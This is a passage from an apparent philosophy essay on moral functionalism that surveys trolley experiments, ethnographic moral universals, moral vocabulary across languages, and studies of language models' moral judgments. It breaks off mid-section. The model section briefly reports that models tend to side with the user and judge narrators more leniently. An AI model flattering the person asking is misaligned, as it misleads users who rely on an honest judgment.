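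The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch, but about equally unwilling to push. The two groups' estimates of what others would accept did not differ significantly. Jiang and Harvey suspect that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. This explanation is speculative, and the Chinese sample was also 13 years younger on average, but the explanation fits a pattern in the 42-country study. Awad and colleagues found that people approved of sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to replace one's friends and associates. They suggested that people there have more to lose by seeming untrustworthy, as those who endorse such sacrifices often do. Some of the variation between countries may therefore reflect what people will admit to rather than what they believe.

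If researchers allow for all this, the choices are evidence about input clauses, since they show which non-moral facts affect a verdict and in which direction. They show how users compare two outcomes more than what users think is right or wrong. A user who makes the car swerve may think that it must swerve, that it may do either, or that both outcomes are wrong but swerving is less bad. A single click cannot distinguish these judgments, so it cannot show how "must", "may" and "wrong" are connected, which is what internal clauses describe. Bago's acceptability ratings are closer to a verdict, but they also use only one moral term, so they cannot show how it is connected to others.

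Output clauses concern what people do as a result of their moral judgments, and people who say what an imaginary car should do do not have to act on their answer. Experiments that compare what people would do with what they think is permissible are slightly more relevant. They suggest that a sizeable minority would do something they believe is wrong, at least when five lives depend on it. But participants are predicting their behavior in a railway emergency that hardly anyone will ever face, and an output clause requires only that people *tend* to avoid what they think is wrong.

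The trolley results bear on which property could be the best deserver. If all that matters is total happiness, flipping the switch and pushing the man should be equally acceptable, because each kills one person and saves five. But in all 42 countries, fewer people accepted the push than the switch. A moral functionalist who thinks that "wrong" refers to lowering total happiness would have to treat this difference as a mistake in folk morality that people in very different countries share.

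## Ethnographic records and moral vocabulary

Anthropologists who spend a year or more in a community can record moral rules that no questionnaire writer would think to ask about. Their books also cover many societies that the online studies missed. But the books are hard to compare, because the anthropologists had different interests and often noted moral opinions only when they happened to hear them.

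Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from reports of other societies' customs. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was condemned by at least one whole society. David Hume thought that people in all nations and ages had valued qualities such as justice, courage and friendship. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for evidence to decide between these views.

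### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues were testing morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. They took these problems from evolutionary biology and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. For example, two men who want the same field can fight until one is badly hurt. Both lose less if each shows how tough he is and the weaker man gives way, if they divide the field, or if they leave it to whoever had it first. This is how the theory explains the moral value of bravery, respect for superiors, fairness and property. It also includes three other kinds of cooperation: helping one's family, helping one's group, and returning favours and injuries. It predicts that people in every society will consider all seven morally good.

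The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. The paragraphs came from a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of reliable material. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements.

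Of the 962 moral evaluations of the seven behaviours, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs reported that people on Chuuk valued respect for property.

The coders often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral evaluation, but never about whether an evaluation was positive or negative. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure. The number of positive evaluations is less certain, because the coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" as evidence that people thought respecting property was good, and an anthropologist can write about property rights without having heard anyone call theft wrong.

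### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies with a computer. They listed words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs. (Heroism replaced bravery and included generosity.) They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which word counts indicated that a value was present. This table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value:

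| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 | Computer, 196 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery or heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The computer's labels matched the human coders' about 80% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have matched them 94% of the time, because the coders had found family values in only 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer flagged 579 paragraphs, and the coders had found no family values in 469 of them.

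Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably made similar errors in both groups of societies, so the true figures for the other 196 should be close to those the human coders found in the 60. This is reasonable, although the computer's figures for the 196 are seven to 19 points lower, perhaps because anthropologists have written less about those societies.

Word counts also cannot distinguish praise from blame. A paragraph saying it is good to help one's family would get the same score as one saying it is bad. The larger study shows that ethnographers in all parts of the world write about these seven subjects, but the evidence that people approve of the behaviour still comes mainly from the original 60 societies. Language models can take context into account, and Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) used one in *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models* to code descriptions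 of ritual fasting in 56 societies. A similar study of moral evaluations could check the finding about approval.

### Values missing from the list

The coding, like the questionnaires, covered only the values that the researchers had chosen. Curry and colleagues acknowledge finding other moral matters, including honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality and what gods and ancestors expect. In a comment published with their paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom added the treatment of the dead and simple violence. He suspected that walking up to a stranger and punching him in the face would get someone into trouble anywhere. *Moral Development*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, likewise reports that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, though they differ over whether people may use force to defend their honour.

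Curry and colleagues reply that violence is not a separate moral subject, since people condemn it when it damages cooperation but approve of it as punishment or self-defence. They think many sexual rules also concern cooperation. Adultery, for instance, breaks an agreement between partners. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, mention the Indian prohibition on killing cows. Curry and colleagues suggest that people may see cows as members of the family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude, or as signs of wealth and status.

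A theory that can explain one taboo in four ways could probably explain almost any taboo. But moral functionalists do not need to know why a rule arose. If people in one society believe that killing cows is wrong and people in another do not, their folk moralities differ by an input clause, whether or not the rule helps anyone cooperate. The seven values are therefore good candidates for shared clauses, but they do not completely describe any society's folk morality.

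One way around the problem is to take moral categories from the records themselves. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with lists of acts that people believed the gods would punish, taken from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent ethnographies. AI models derived general moral categories from the lists, and these categories performed well when human respondents and other models compared them with existing theories. But the lists record only acts believed to bring divine punishment, so they may omit wrongs that only people punished.

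### Priorities, exceptions and silence

People's approval of an act does not show how much it matters to them. Curry and colleagues concede that they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled conflicts between values. Their impression was that some societies put family before the wider group while others did the reverse, and that the duty of revenge only sometimes outweighed the wish for peace. Their theory predicts such differences because societies face different problems. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, found some support for this in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust and universalist moral values were more prominent in the tales of groups that used money and traded with other communities.

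People can also agree on a value while disagreeing about whom it protects. The coding instructions defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". This fits the Bedouin view, which Alfano and colleagues quote, that a man who steals his enemy's cattle should be proud of it. But "theft is wrong" and "theft from one of us is wrong" are different input clauses, and raiding an enemy's cattle is wrong only under the first. The societies in the original study also varied in who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. An abolitionist and a slaveholder might both say that everyone should respect property but disagree about whether a person can be property.

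The human coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven values in each society, and only one among the Somali and the Khasi of India. Curry and colleagues argue that a gap in the record does not mean that people reject the value, since anthropologists were not looking for these seven. They found more values in societies with more paragraphs in the record, but the correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so thin records are probably not the whole explanation. Fairness was rare partly because the coders counted sharing only when it settled or prevented a dispute, even though the records contained plenty of praise for sharing in general.

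A society may value a behavior that its ethnographic record doesn't mention. Curry and colleagues say that they found no society that was explicitly indifferent to any of the seven cooperative behaviors they studied. Alfano and colleagues later found a possible exception. An ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes. The !Kung may still admire people who endure pain or risk their lives for others, which Curry and colleagues also counted as bravery, but this report is better evidence of a difference between societies than a record that doesn't mention bravery would be.

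### Who speaks for a culture

All these studies treat a society as if it had one set of moral opinions. The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued against this view in her 1997 book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*. Every society has people who question its customs, and an outsider who reports what "the culture" believes has to decide whose opinion counts. An anthropologist who asks only chiefs whether people should obey chiefs may learn very little about what everyone else thinks.

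Two accounts of the Navajo in the archive appear to conflict. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo believe people must repay every debt, and that anyone outside the family who helps will usually expect something in return. The philosopher John Ladd reported that the Navajo regard help as free and have no concept of a moral obligation to return it. One of them may have misunderstood, or they may have spoken to Navajo who disagreed with each other. Even respected teachers in a single tradition can disagree. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on Curry's study, points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

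Bloom asked Curry and colleagues about anarchists, who reject deference, and about utilitarians who see no special duty to relatives. They replied that they had looked for such views and found none, so people who hold them are probably outliers. But a search of ethnographies is a poor way to find dissenters, because ethnographers usually summarize what most people in a society think. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the archive cannot show how opinions differ between old and young, men and women, or rich and poor.

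Moody-Adams's argument weakens the evidence for both moral agreement and moral disagreement between societies. If some people in the second village already doubt that breaking an ancestral custom is wrong, the villages differ less than their official rules do. Jackson's moral communities need not match cultures, and dissenters may even support his view. A woman who objects to a custom because it is cruel to widows expects her neighbours to agree that cruelty is bad, and Jackson thinks moral argument needs this kind of shared starting point.

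### Whether "wrong" and "immoral" have translations

Ethnographers mostly describe other people's moral views in English. To Ramsify a folk morality, someone must first find its moral terms in the language those people speak.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that all languages have words for "good" and "bad" but that many have no exact equivalents of the English "right" and "wrong". English speakers use both of these words for answers to sums as well as for conduct. If she is correct, a theory built around "right" and "wrong" may suit English better than it suits many other languages. Moral functionalists could build the theory around "good" and "bad" instead, but these words also apply to weather, tools and food, so functionalists would need a way to pick out the moral uses.

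"Immoral" is harder to translate. In 2015 Emma Buchtel and colleagues compared what Chinese and Western participants called immoral, using examples of behaviour from ordinary people. Westerners linked immorality closely to harm. Chinese participants were more likely to use the corresponding Chinese word, *bu daode*, for uncivilized behaviour, such as spitting in public, than for exceptionally harmful acts.

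Vilius Dranseika, Renatas Berniūnas and Vytis Silius found a similar difference in 2018 when they compared the United States with mainland China. Americans separated typically immoral from typically uncultured behaviour much more sharply than Chinese participants separated *bu daode* from *bu wenming*, the Chinese word for "uncultured". Berniūnas later studied *yos surtakhuun*, the usual Mongolian translation of "morality", and found that Mongolians did not typically associate it with harm or unfairness, although Western psychologists would expect them to.

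Chinese people may still think murder is more serious than spitting and condemn it in other words, for instance by calling it a crime. But the results show that a researcher who asks people in two countries whether an act is "immoral" may be asking two different questions. This is a bigger problem for questionnaires than for moral functionalism, because moral functionalists mainly want to define words such as "right", "good" and "ought", and a language could have all of these without having a word for morality.

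Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues avoided the word "moral" in a 2018 study of more than 600 people at eight sites, including communities of foragers, herders and small farmers. They asked participants to list what makes a person good and what makes a person bad. This method lets people name their own concerns and works for those who cannot read, but the lists may include qualities that are not moral, such as being amusing or skilled at hunting. The participants also played a game in which they could secretly break the rules to favour someone. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules. This is weak but useful evidence about output clauses, since it connects people's moral ideas with what they do.

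### Is the moral domain a historical invention?

Deciding which items on such a list are moral assumes a line between moral norms and other norms, such as those of etiquette, law and religion. The philosopher Edouard Machery doubts that people everywhere draw this line, a view he defended in "Morality: A Historical Invention", a chapter of the *Atlas of Moral Psychology*. He accepts that every society has norms and that people are prepared to enforce them, but denies that every society singles out some of its norms as moral. In an earlier chapter in *Evolution of Morality*, Machery and Mallon (2010) concluded that the strongest version of the claim that morality evolved had no empirical support.

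The main evidence against Machery comes from Turiel's work with children. Turiel and his colleagues asked how bad an act was, whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it or if it happened somewhere else, and why it was wrong. Children typically said that hitting was worse than leaving the classroom without permission, that it would be wrong even without a rule and in other places, and that it was wrong because it hurt someone. In many cultures, the answers seemed to fall into two neat groups. Because the questions did not use the word "moral", children could make the distinction without having a name for it.

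Machery (2012) argues in *Delineating the Moral Domain* that the groups looked clear-cut because the researchers had chosen a narrow range of acts. Haidt's poorer participants, for example, said some harmless acts were wrong everywhere. In a 2007 study, Daniel Kelly and colleagues described a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Participants judged some harmful acts of this kind to be worse today than in the past, and thought an authority's permission could affect how wrong they were.

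Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated the test and asked people to explain their answers. Around 15% to 20% of participants treated acts such as whipping and torture as wrong only in some places, or only without permission. About half said that hurting soldiers to train them was acceptable if an authority had approved it. Many explained that the victim had consented or that the act was useful, so Sousa and colleagues thought the answers did not count against Turiel's theory. Machery replies that this reasoning would protect the theory from almost any evidence, since people who approve of torture will nearly always say it is useful.

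Machery is right about torture, but a soldier who has agreed to harsh training is arguably not a victim in the same sense. Most people in Sousa's study also answered the questions about whipping and torture as Turiel would expect. The features Turiel identified may tend to occur together, though not always, which would be enough for a moral functionalist.

Machery, Stephen Stich and Joseph Henrich also developed a more direct test. Participants read 20 opinions from various cultures, such as the American view that fair-skinned people should wear sunscreen on the beach. They said whether they agreed with each opinion, and then whether their answer was a moral judgment. In a 2016 talk, whose abstract appears in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, Machery reported that the scope of morality is neither fixed, as Turiel held, nor simply wider among religious people, as Haidt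 suggested. A 2021 study he published with Sydney Levine and others found that Mormons and Muslims tended to treat their religious rules as moral but Jews did not. Hindus did not seem to make the same kind of distinction between moral and non-moral matters.

This supports Machery, but the test relies on the word "moral", which translators find difficult. Hindu participants may lack the distinction, or they may draw it in a way the word does not capture.

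### Sharing a role without sharing a word

Moral functionalists can reply that a society may have the role of "wrong" without a word that matches it exactly. Alfano and colleagues make a similar point about cooperation, comparing local customs to eating utensils, which differ from place to place but do the same job. Jackson could add that a pattern in people's judgments need not have a name. If people in a third village have no word for "wrong" but refuse to beat a man for amusement, teach their children not to, and shun anyone who does, they have something like an input clause and an output clause.

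An ethnographer asked the Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea what their word *igege* covered. The examples included not stealing a man's vegetables, canoes or spears, not fishing in his waters, and not taking his dog to hunt. He translated the word as "moral law" or "moral prohibition", but these examples all concern other people's possessions, so "property law" fits just as well. To choose between the translations, he would need to know whether the Orokaiva also applied *igege* to cruelty or lying, and how it related to their words for good people and deserved punishment.

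The reply works less well when a language divides the role between several words. Suppose a language has one word for acts that injure people, another for acts that offend the ancestors, and no word that covers both. Its speakers avoid both kinds of act and teach their children to do the same. A translator could use "wrong" for either word or for the two combined, but Ramsifying the speakers' theory would produce two properties where the English theory has one.

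Languages may also differ in the non-moral words they use to describe acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the philosopher David Velleman has argued that communities divide up types of action differently, so they sometimes cannot straightforwardly disagree about whether an act is right. This would be a problem for input clauses, which must contain a description of the act being judged. The Garifuna of Central America, for example, have a verb, *agriaha*, for giving birth to a child, feeding it and keeping it alive. Parents owe this to their children, who owe them support in return once grown. English has no single verb for it, but the ethnographer who recorded the word explained it in a sentence or two. As long as outsiders can explain such a word in English, they can state the clause that uses it and ask whether they accept it too.

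## Moral views in web text and in models trained on it

People write down their own moral views on the web in hundreds of languages, usually unprompted. Anyone extracting folk morality from text would probably start with a worldwide scrape of web pages, partly because no questionnaire writer has chosen the topics. But someone still has to choose the pages, which affects the moral views the scrape contains.

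### Whose text a scrape contains

Common Crawl is a non-profit foundation that publishes a huge archive of web pages. Common Crawl describes this archive as a primary source of training data for many large language models, typically after other organisations have filtered it. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers:

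| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

A language whose share of pages equaled its share of speakers would have a 1 in the last column. German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) gives a newer figure for English, roughly 41% of the latest crawl.

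These percentages are approximate. Common Crawl identifies each page's main language with software that recognises 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, warns that the crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Language is also a poor guide to whose morality a page reflects, since people in Lagos and Delhi write in English too.

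Within each language, some writers are much easier to find than others. Common Crawl's software prioritises sites that are well linked to the rest of the web, so it may never reach a village association's page that nobody links to. Burns adds that many site owners now block such software without realising it, because their security services do so by default.

State media produce a substantial share of the web text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of filtered web text. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur and 8.3% in Turkmen, mostly from outlets under state control, but 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. A researcher who used the Uyghur pages to study Uyghur moral opinion would partly be studying what officials want Uyghurs to read.

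Wilson and colleagues report that other AI models, rather than people, generated about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the model Phi-4.

People in most of the small-scale societies in Barrett's study of intentions have probably written very little web text, and anthropologists and visitors wrote much of what is online about them. Even people who write online do most of their scolding, gossiping and apologising aloud or in private messages, which web crawls do not collect.

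Developers then filter the text further, usually discarding duplicates, spam, offensive language and pages that look badly written. An angry post in which a man calls his brother a thief could be removed as offensive or badly written, although it may show how people use the word "thief" better than a polished essay on property would. The datasets that developers share also lean further towards English. Wilson and colleagues found that English-only datasets made up 57% of the volume of data labelled by language on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets.

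### Truisms that do no work

Even a web scrape that represented everyone equally would contain many truisms that people repeat sincerely but do not use when they apply moral words. Robinson calls these truisms "epiphenomenal" and gives an example from everyday psychology. Many people have absorbed the view that mind and body are separate, but they can still judge whether a friend is in pain the same way everyone else does, by looking at the friend's face.

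A moral example might be "lying is always wrong", which appears in sermons, school rules and collections of quotations. Suppose a woman posts on a forum that she lied to her violent ex-husband about where she lives. People who would sincerely repeat the saying may tell her that she did nothing wrong, because the clause they follow has an exception that the saying lacks. A program that counted general statements would put the saying into the Ramsey sentence without the exception, and no property that permits her lie could then satisfy that sentence.

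Robinson thinks researchers are more likely to collect such truisms when they question people about their intuitions than when they observe them using words unselfconsciously. He also thinks that observing them could be a massive task requiring many linguists. Web text makes this more practical because it already records people using moral words for their own purposes. But it mixes those uses with sermons and quotations, and a saying copied by a thousand sites will appear more often than the one thread in which people worked out an exception to it.

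Advice forums are probably closer to everyday moral practice than most web pages. One of the best known is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. But commenters there know they have an audience, and many of them are probably American, since nearly half of Reddit's daily users were in the United States in late 2024.

### What text records about each kind of clause

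Text is probably best at recording internal clauses, because people who argue in writing connect moral words with one another. "It was unfair, so you owe her an apology" connects unfairness with obligation. Millions of such sentences could show how "must", "may" and "wrong" are related, which clicks on the Moral Machine could not.

Web text also contains many input clauses, but in misleading proportions. People write about acts that are shocking or disputed and seldom mention what everyone accepts. In the first of the imaginary villages, nobody would bother to write that beating someone for amusement is wrong, though they might argue for weeks about the noise of roof repairs. A clause's frequency is therefore a poor measure of how many people accept it. Writers also leave out facts their readers already know, such as that the victim of a theft on Yasawa was a tourist resort.

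Output clauses, which link moral judgments to conduct, leave the weakest record in text. A woman may write that eating meat is wrong without saying whether she eats it, and if she does say, she has a reason to make herself look consistent. Diaries and confessions are sometimes more candid. To find out whether judgments affect conduct, researchers need to observe both in the same people, as Purzycki and colleagues did with their game.

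### Asking models about other countries

One public collection of web text contains more than 240 trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read, so researchers have been tempted to use language models as a summary of such text. A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, so the probability it assigns to a sentence depends partly on what people have written. If "divorce is wrong" gets a higher probability than "divorce is acceptable", the training text may lean towards condemning divorce.

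Four researchers at Utrecht University applied this idea to the World Values Survey and the Pew survey in two studies in 2025. For *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, they gave five small models pairs of sentences, one stating that an act such as abortion was always justifiable in a particular country and the other that it was never justifiable. They subtracted the log probability of the "never" sentence from that of the "always" sentence, repeated this with other wordings, and averaged the results to get a moral score for each country and topic.

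The models' scores made countries look much too similar. On the World Values Survey topics, the variance between countries was roughly 4 to 19 times larger in people's answers than in the models' scores. Homosexuality was one of the two most divisive topics in both surveys, but two of the models put it among the topics on which countries most agreed. The researchers concluded that the models gave a "homogenized" view of morality that was more permissive than people's actual views.

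The size of this gap is uncertain, because a difference in log probability has no natural equivalent on a survey scale. The models were also tiny by current standards, and some were trained almost entirely on English text. When such a model completes a sentence about Egypt, it relies mainly on what people have written about Egyptians in English, which may differ greatly from what Egyptians write about themselves.

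The other study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), tested about 20 models, including larger ones. Three OpenAI models did comparatively well, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 to 0.68 with Pew. Many other models had correlations near zero, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a correlation of −0.60 with Pew. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked at least two of the OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for a numerical rating instead of measuring probabilities.

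These results contradict the homogenized picture less than they seem to. Suppose a model rated divorce as fairly acceptable and theft as unacceptable, with the same scores for every country. Its scores would still correlate with the survey, because people nearly everywhere are more tolerant of divorce than of theft, even though they captured no cultural differences. A correlation of 0.5 across all countries and topics could therefore come largely from predicting which acts most people condemn.

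Both studies also replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 on a World Values Survey scale that starts at 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents gave no answer and the rest averaged 5, the country would score 4.5, so the method makes people look stricter than they are. This may explain some of the difference in permissiveness.

The models' correlations with the Pew answers ranged from −0.60 to 0.68, even though nearly all of them were trained largely on web text. The moral opinions in that text are unlikely to differ enough between models to explain this range. Much of it must come from how developers built and tuned the models, or from how researchers extracted the scores.

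### When the language changes the verdict

If text in each language reflected its speakers' folk morality, a model's answers in Hindi should match Hindi speakers' views. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested this with 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used translated moral problems from English and Chinese sources, and dilemmas that speakers of all six languages had judged in their own language.

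The models' verdicts varied a good deal with the language. On the dilemmas that native speakers had judged, the models agreed best with English speakers, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. Using Chinese gave no advantage on the problems from a Chinese source. A change of verdict in Hindi is therefore poor evidence of a distinctively Hindi morality in the training text, because the models may work less well in Hindi or the Hindi dilemmas may have been harder.

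The explanations for the verdicts were more alike across languages than the verdicts themselves. Farid and colleagues took the explanations from their best-performing model and used a second model to score them for ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning ranked first in every language but Hindi, one of the six, where reasoning about duties did. An expert checked 40 explanations and mostly agreed with the scores. But the researchers chose the list of theories, just as other researchers chose the values in the questionnaires.

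Farid and colleagues take the similar explanations as a sign that the models rely on shared moral abstractions. Robinson's point about truisms suggests another reading. If the stated principles stay much the same while the verdicts change, those principles cannot determine the verdicts. The explanations may resemble what people write to justify a moral opinion and have little connection to how the model reached its verdict.

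Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, investigated why models' verdicts change with the language of the question. A model asked in Chinese normally also writes out its reasoning in Chinese, so either the language of the question or that of the reasoning could change the verdict. The researchers therefore tested nine models on all four combinations of the two languages, such as an English story with instructions to reason in Chinese. The models had to decide whether the narrator had behaved badly in 847 conflicts from the Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

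On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the written reasoning shifted the percentage of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 points, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. The figures for the Chinese stories were almost the same. These averages understate how often individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even the most consistent model reversed up to 16% of its verdicts between conditions.

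The order of moral priorities was more stable. Li and colleagues scored each story on the six moral foundations and calculated how strongly each foundation predicted a guilty verdict. The rankings of the foundations had an average correlation of 0.88 between conditions. In their view, the models mainly became more or less lenient, without adopting different values.

Surveys of people often show a similar pattern of shared priorities and different degrees of severity. But here a single model, trained on a single body of text, gave both the English and Chinese verdicts. The Chinese reasoning was about four times shorter, which could explain the difference in severity, though a researcher who saw only the answers might attribute it to different moral standards in the two languages' texts. Bad translation is probably not the main explanation, because Li and colleagues got much the same result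 with a different translation program.

### Models that sound like the average person

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) turned the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas into text in 107 languages and compared models' choices with those of people from over 200 countries. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the models matched human preferences well in some languages and poorly in others. It also describes separate work in which larger models favoured the same groups as people did overall, but far more consistently.

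This exaggeration matters for any attempt to recover folk morality. A model that spared the young in every crash would agree with the majority on the Moral Machine, but its answers would hide the minority's disagreement. They would suggest a firm rule about age where people are divided.

Models can also blur differences by giving answers that are close to everyone's. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared story morals written by people and models in several languages. On average, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were more similar to individual people's than those people's were to one another. An answer can do this just by being in the middle. If two people answer 2 and 8, they are six points apart, but an answer of 5 is only three points from each. The models' morals were also more alike across languages than people's were. Readers generally preferred human morals from their own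 culture to those from other cultures, but they liked the models' morals best, so people's approval of an answer does not show that it represents their culture.

Research on newer models has not produced clearer results. The first of two studies in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested six leading models in nine languages and found no support for any of its five preregistered hypotheses.

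Newer models are also harder to examine. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, by measuring the probabilities of their possible answers. The researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide those probabilities. They ran the five models without step-by-step reasoning because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned, so the study did not test the models the way many people now use them.

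### Why an answer says little about the text

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further on example answers and people's ratings, partly to make it helpful and inoffensive. This later training may explain why nearly every model in Li's study was more lenient than the human verdicts. On the Reddit stories, the models judged the narrator at fault 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.6% for the forum. The models may also have favored the narrator because the narrator was the person asking, and earlier research had found that models tend to side with the user. Their leniency therefore does not show that web text is lenient.

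Tracing a model's answer to its sources is difficult even when developers publish the training text. Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data for phrases from the model's moral explanations. Only about 3% of the tokens in the English explanations matched word for word. Over 90% of the documents matching the English explanations came from a web crawl, compared with 18% for the Russian explanations. The researchers note that a matching phrase does not prove that the document caused the judgment. The low overlap suggests that the model was not copying moral opinions, but it also means that nobody can identify the pages that led to a particular judgment.

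A model's answer therefore depends on the corpus, later training, the wording of the question, the language the model reasons in and its skill in that language. The answer is reasonable evidence that a moral opinion is familiar in writing. It is much weaker evidence that most writers hold it, and weaker still as evidence of what people who do not write think.

### What better evidence would look like

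To study the text itself, researchers could sample pages by language and region, record who published them, and ask native speakers to read each moral claim in context. The readers would note whether the writer was praising or blaming, and whether the writer was judging a case or reciting a principle. A language model could help sort the claims if people checked its work in every language.

Researchers could test which sayings affect moral judgments by asking people whether they accept a saying and then having them judge cases where it implies an unwelcome conclusion. If those who agree that lying is always wrong excuse the woman who deceived her ex-husband as readily as everyone else does, the saying does not belong in an account of their folk morality without an exception.

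Models would be more informative in a controlled experiment. Researchers could train identical models on text from different communities, with no later training, and test how well each one predicts people's verdicts on stories absent from its training text. A model trained on Egyptian text should predict Egyptians' verdicts better than a model trained on the same amount of German text. If it did not, either the text would contain little that is distinctive about Egyptian morality or the model would have failed to learn it. Human readers could then search the text for differences that the model had not learned.

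Researchers would still have to visit people who write little or nothing. To learn about output clauses, they would also have to observe how people behave. If villagers who never go online judged the same stories differently from people in their country who do, collecting more web text would not correct the error.

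## What a common core would pick out

Suppose researchers had listed every clause that each moral community accepts. The lists would differ, so the researchers would have to combine them into one theory before they could Ramsify it. The most cautious method is to keep only the common core, the clauses that appear on every list.

### Fixing the subject

Robinson describes how philosophers might use a core of shared beliefs to explain away disagreement. The core fixes what everyone is talking about, and people can be mistaken in their other beliefs about it, which form a periphery. For example, every community might accept that it is wrong to cause pain for amusement, but some might approve of fishing for sport because they think fish feel no pain. "Wrong" would mean the same to all of them, and biologists could find out who was mistaken about fishing.

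With a common core, no community could complain that other people's opinions had defined its moral words. Researchers would not have to decide how much weight to give a community that is large or writes a lot online.

Robinson says this strategy works only if a principle is more than a summary of people's verdicts about particular cases, because otherwise it cannot correct them. If "helping relatives is right" just means that people usually approve when someone helps a relative, it gives nobody a reason to overrule an unusual verdict. The core would then consist of the verdicts themselves, and communities disagree about many of those. Robinson also suspects that short general principles are more likely than verdicts to be empty truisms. This is a worry for a common core, because the principles everyone accepts would probably be short and general.

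### Fewer clauses, more realizers

The main difficulty is a matter of logic. Let T be one community's full theory and let C be the core, which has the same moral terms but only some of T's clauses. Any realizer of T makes all of T's clauses true. Every clause of C is also a clause of T, so the same realizer makes all of C's clauses true. If R(T) is the set of T's realizers and R(C) is the set of C's, then

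R(T) ⊆ R(C)

Removing clauses therefore never reduces the number of realizers, and it adds one for every set of properties that satisfies all the remaining clauses but not all the removed ones.

The same reasoning applies to every community, so if two communities' theories have different realizers, the core has at least those two. When each community's theory has a realizer, then, the core can have a single realizer only if all the communities already shared it. A core could improve on the full theories if nothing satisfied them, perhaps because each included a clause about a different imaginary spirit that punishes wrongdoers. But the communities' theories might then already have the same best deserver.

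Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raised a similar problem for Jackson, whose definitions assume that only one set of properties satisfies folk morality. He warned that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, several things may do so. Lewis's view of properties allows many candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that for any set of actual and possible objects, however mixed, there is a property that all and only its members have.

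### Three villages and a field

Suppose that people in a hill village, a river village and a forest village all accept three clauses:

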